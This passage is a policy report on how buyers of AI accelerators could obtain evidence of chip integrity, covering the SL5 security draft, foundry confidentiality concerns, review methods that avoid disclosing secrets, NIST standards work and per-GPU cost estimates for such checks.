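An AI developer that rents these chips is in much the same position as a buyer of Nvidia's chips, because someone else has the files. The cloud company could give the developer an assurance case and let an independent reviewer examine the detailed evidence. Cloud companies compete for a few very large AI customers, so one of them might offer this to win a contract.

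### What AI security proposals ask for

AI developers have a direct interest in the evidence. A developer that ordered 500,000 GPUs would be buying a tenth of a year's production, for about $25 billion at $50,000 each. Nvidia would listen to a customer that large, although it could still fill other orders first if GPUs were scarce. A developer that rents has no contract with Nvidia and has to work through its cloud provider.

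A 2024 report by RAND, a research organization, set out five security levels for protecting AI models. The highest, SL5, is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the world's most capable states. The most detailed public proposal, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), builds on that report with a first draft of requirements for reaching SL5. Following the draft is voluntary, and the contributors, who include security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, do not necessarily endorse all of it.

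The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Even two years would amount to 2,000 person-years, 40 times the maximum NSA assumes for an LoA2 attack. SL5 is therefore closer to LoA3.

Thiergart and colleagues recognize that someone who modifies a chip during manufacturing could install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. Their requirements for accelerators include:

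- **Before tapeout:** Contracts specify security features such as encrypted links between accelerators and memory that the host computer cannot read.
- **During design and manufacture:** The chip company uses anti-tamper methods throughout, and its suppliers accept the same security terms.
- **Before acceptance:** The buyer tests a sample to check that the security features work, for example that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.
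- **Before and during use:** The buyer inspects critical hardware with methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests.

These requirements would make it harder to steal a model through the host computer or the cables. They are weaker against a hidden circuit, which could stay dormant during a sample test. Encrypted links keep outsiders from reading or changing the data, but a corrupted accelerator with valid keys could still send false gradients to other accelerators.

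The draft is also much less specific about manufacturing evidence than DoD's method. It refers developers to general federal guidance for many of the supply-chain controls, and it does not list the wafer counts or machine logs that a foundry should provide. The draft suggests that DoD's Trusted Foundry program could help with some components, but private companies can use the program only when contracting for the government, and no accredited fab could make the GPU.

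SL5's network rules would partly make up for this. The draft prohibits connections between the training network and the outside world, and sets a physical limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold a model's weights. If the limit were one megabyte a second, even a hidden circuit that took over the whole connection would need about 12 days to send out a one-terabyte model. The developer could impose this protection without Nvidia's help, but it would do little against sabotage inside the cluster.

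Timing may be AI developers' main problem. The SL5 group wants them to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, but designing new security features into a chip takes years. A developer that wants those features in 2029 has to negotiate with chip companies well before then.

### Why the chip companies might refuse

TSMC's advantage over Intel and Samsung comes from its process. A competitor could learn a great deal from a log of temperatures, gas flows and etching times about how TSMC gets a high share of working chips from each wafer. The US government now owns part of Intel, so TSMC has an extra reason to worry about giving such data to American officials, even if the reviewers have no connection to that investment.

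TSMC also has to keep its customers' information confidential. The best way to spot odd treatment of Nvidia's wafers is to compare them with other wafers made on the same process, some of which belong to Nvidia's competitors. Production counts alone could reveal how many chips a company was about to sell.

Nvidia's source code is just as sensitive, and a reviewer would also need permission from the owners of any licensed circuits, as the GPS and RAMP trials showed. *How greater transparency from IP Vendors can enhance national security* (Oberg, 2024) explains that IP vendors are willing to give customers assurances as long as nobody sees the inner workings of their designs. They fear losing their competitive advantage and a steady source of income.

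The companies could also worry about lawsuits. Ordinary production creates many harmless anomalies, and a reviewer would record them in writing. If a GPU later failed, a customer's lawyers could ask why TSMC had shipped a lot that a reviewer had flagged. A contract could limit this liability by stating that a flag is a request for more investigation and doesn't mean the chip is defective.

### How to review a chip without disclosing its secrets

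A reviewer could work inside the factory and report only a conclusion. TSMC would keep the records on its own computers, and the reviewer could not copy them. Independent assessors already work beside DoD's trusted suppliers. The reviewer would need enough access to choose which records to check, because TSMC could otherwise show only favorable ones. People who understand a 4 nm process and have no ties to a competitor would also be hard to find.

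Another option is to let outsiders query the data without seeing it. Coleman notes that nobody can standardize the manufacturing process, because every manufacturer's is different and secret, but that DoD could standardize an independent check that queries the data each process produces. An evaluator might ask how many lots of a certain GPU waited more than 24 hours between two steps. TSMC's software would return a number, and the evaluator would ask for an explanation only if the number was unusual.

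Even short answers can reveal secrets. Suppose a competitor knows a process temperature to within a range of 1,000 degrees. Ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions would narrow it down to about one degree, because each answer halves the range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. TSMC and the evaluators would therefore need to agree on a fixed list of questions. TSMC could also give the evaluators a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log, which would let them detect later changes without revealing the contents, but wouldn't help them detect entries that were false from the start.

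Physical sampling requires the least from TSMC. A laboratory would choose GPUs at random from a buyer's deliveries and compare their dies with the approved layout. Nvidia would have to let the laboratory use the layout, but the laboratory could report only whether the dies matched and where they differed. This would be a good check for altered masks, but someone would still have to review the design.

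Oberg proposes that vendors of licensed circuits supply an evidence package listing the security requirements they set, the weaknesses they looked for and the results. Oberg co-founded Cycuity, which sells software for this kind of work. The package would save a lot of time checking for ordinary flaws, but it wouldn't show whether the vendor, or someone working there, had hidden something on purpose.

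These methods would work best together. An on-site reviewer could check that the answers to queries matched the original logs, and the laboratory could check that the finished dies matched the design another team had reviewed.

### NIST's work on common standards

If every buyer asked for its own review, TSMC would have good reason to refuse them all. A common standard would let one review serve many buyers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards, held a workshop on hardware security on January 26, 2026. The agenda (NIST, 2026) included talks from Intel on scaling up security assurance, Micron on memory, and Keysight on attacks against chips that run AI models.

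The workshop report, NIST IR 8615, came out that September. Its authors, Rekhi, Goren and Guo (2026), in *Workshop on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware Into Standards*, describe a call for shared ways of judging trust from evidence, along with pilot programs and purchasing rules that would reward companies for taking part. NIST's *Workshop Report on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards* (2026), a summary of the results, lists five priorities:

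1. Common standards, including tiers of assurance and guidance for AI hardware and packages with several dies
2. Security and traceability throughout a chip's life
3. Supply-chain security, with economic incentives such as procurement requirements
4. Testing that works on a large scale and continues after delivery
5. Training and cooperation between organizations

Tiers would suit accelerators, since some clusters need much more evidence than others. The workshop produced priorities, but someone still has to write the standards. Companies can generally ignore a NIST standard unless a law or contract requires them to follow it, so the proposal for procurement requirements matters.

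NIST also has an early project with the industry association SEMI on tracing chips from design to application (Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi, 2026, *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST*). Tracing could help a buyer spot a swapped GPU, but even a perfect record of where a chip had been would not show that its design was sound.

### What a classified overlay would cost

The Air Force panel heard that adding a classified overlay to a commercial foundry would cost from $200 million to $5 billion. Coleman calls these estimates "not credible without analysis and justification". The highest is 25 times the lowest, which suggests that the people making them were not all pricing the same thing. Any estimate that included a separate production line, which an overlay does not need, would be far too high.

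IBM's security contract for trusted production, worth up to $576 million, is a more useful guide. That figure is near the low end of the range, although the plants the contract covers use much older processes than TSMC's.

Even the highest estimate would be affordable at Nvidia's volume. Spread over five years and 25 million GPUs, the overlay would cost between $8 and $200 per GPU. A weapons program that needed 1,000 chips and had to fund the whole overlay itself would pay between $200,000 and $5 million per chip. But a classified overlay mainly keeps a design secret, whereas the buyer of an accelerator needs evidence of the chip's integrity.

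### An estimate for each GPU

The cost of that evidence depends on how many GPUs share it. If *F* is the yearly cost of checks that cover the whole design and production line, *N* is the number of GPUs made in a year, and *v* is the cost of checking one unit, then

cost per GPU = *F* / *N* + *v*

For the next table, we assume that Nvidia makes five million GPUs and introduces one new design each year. The staffing levels and prices are guesses.

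| Check | Assumption | Cost per year | Cost per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of design and firmware | 200 engineers at $500,000 each | $100 million | $20 |
| Review of factory records | 100 reviewers at $500,000 each | $50 million | $10 |
| Secure rooms and query software | One shared system | $50 million | $10 |
| Taking dies apart | 20 dies at $5 million each | $100 million | $20 |
| X-ray and identity check of every GPU | 15 minutes at $200 an hour | $250 million | $50 |
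| Total | | $550 million | $110 |

The checks would add about 0.2 percent to the price of a $50,000 GPU. If all the shared costs were ten times higher, the checks would cost $650 per GPU, or 1.3 percent of its price. The X-rays would take about 143 machines running day and night, a large but feasible operation.

The price rises quickly if fewer chips share the cost:

| GPUs per year | Cost per GPU |
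|---|---|
| 5 million | $110 |
| 1 million | $350 |
| 300,000 | $1,050 |
| 100,000 | $3,050 |
| 1,000 | About $300,000 |

If one developer paid for the whole program to check a single cluster of 100,000 GPUs, it would add about 6 percent to the price of those GPUs. Other buyers of the same GPU would benefit from the design review for free, so each buyer has a reason to wait for someone else to pay. Nvidia could avoid this by including the cost of the checks in the price of every GPU, and a law or common standard could require its competitors to do the same.

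Two costs missing from the table could be larger than the cost of the checks. One is delay, since a $50,000 GPU with a useful life of five years loses about $27 of value a day. Holding it for four days costs as much as all the checks. To limit the delay, reviewers would need to work while the factory was making the chips and hold back only those that looked suspicious.

The other is false alarms. If the X-rays wrongly flagged 1 percent of GPUs and the buyer threw those away, the loss would be about $500 per GPU made. If a second, $1,000 test could clear them instead, the loss would fall to $10. A cheap check could therefore cost more overall than an expensive one if it raised many more false alarms.

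The estimate also does not cover how many attacks the checks would catch. A buyer could spend $110 per GPU and still miss a well-hidden circuit. Still, the figures suggest that money is not the main obstacle for a product sold in the millions, and permission to see the evidence is much harder to get.

### Moving production to a US fab instead

Some buyers might prefer to pay for American production instead of requiring the evidence. If a 4 nm wafer costs $20,000 in Taiwan and 20 percent more in Arizona, making it in Arizona adds $4,000. One wafer holds enough dies for about 32 GPUs, so each GPU would cost roughly $125 more, about the same as the checks would add.

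Once packaging had moved too, the buyer's supply would be less exposed to trouble in Taiwan but little better protected against tampering, because the design, firmware and memory would be the same. A buyer worried about integrity would do better to spend the money on a design review.

Moving from TSMC to Intel's 18A process would be a bigger change, because Nvidia would have to redesign the chip. If that cost $1 billion, it would add $200 to each GPU in the first year's production. The delay would probably matter more than the expense, since Nvidia releases new products often and a GPU that arrives a year late may be out of date. Intel's Secure Enclave could add cleared staff, but its capacity is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether it could make that many GPUs.

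A US fab would be more useful as a place to start gathering evidence. Nvidia and TSMC could try the on-site review and the fixed list of queries on a few lots of Blackwell dies in Arizona, while a laboratory took apart some of the finished GPUs. The trial would show how much the checks delay production and how many false alarms they raise, the two drawbacks that are hardest to estimate in advance.
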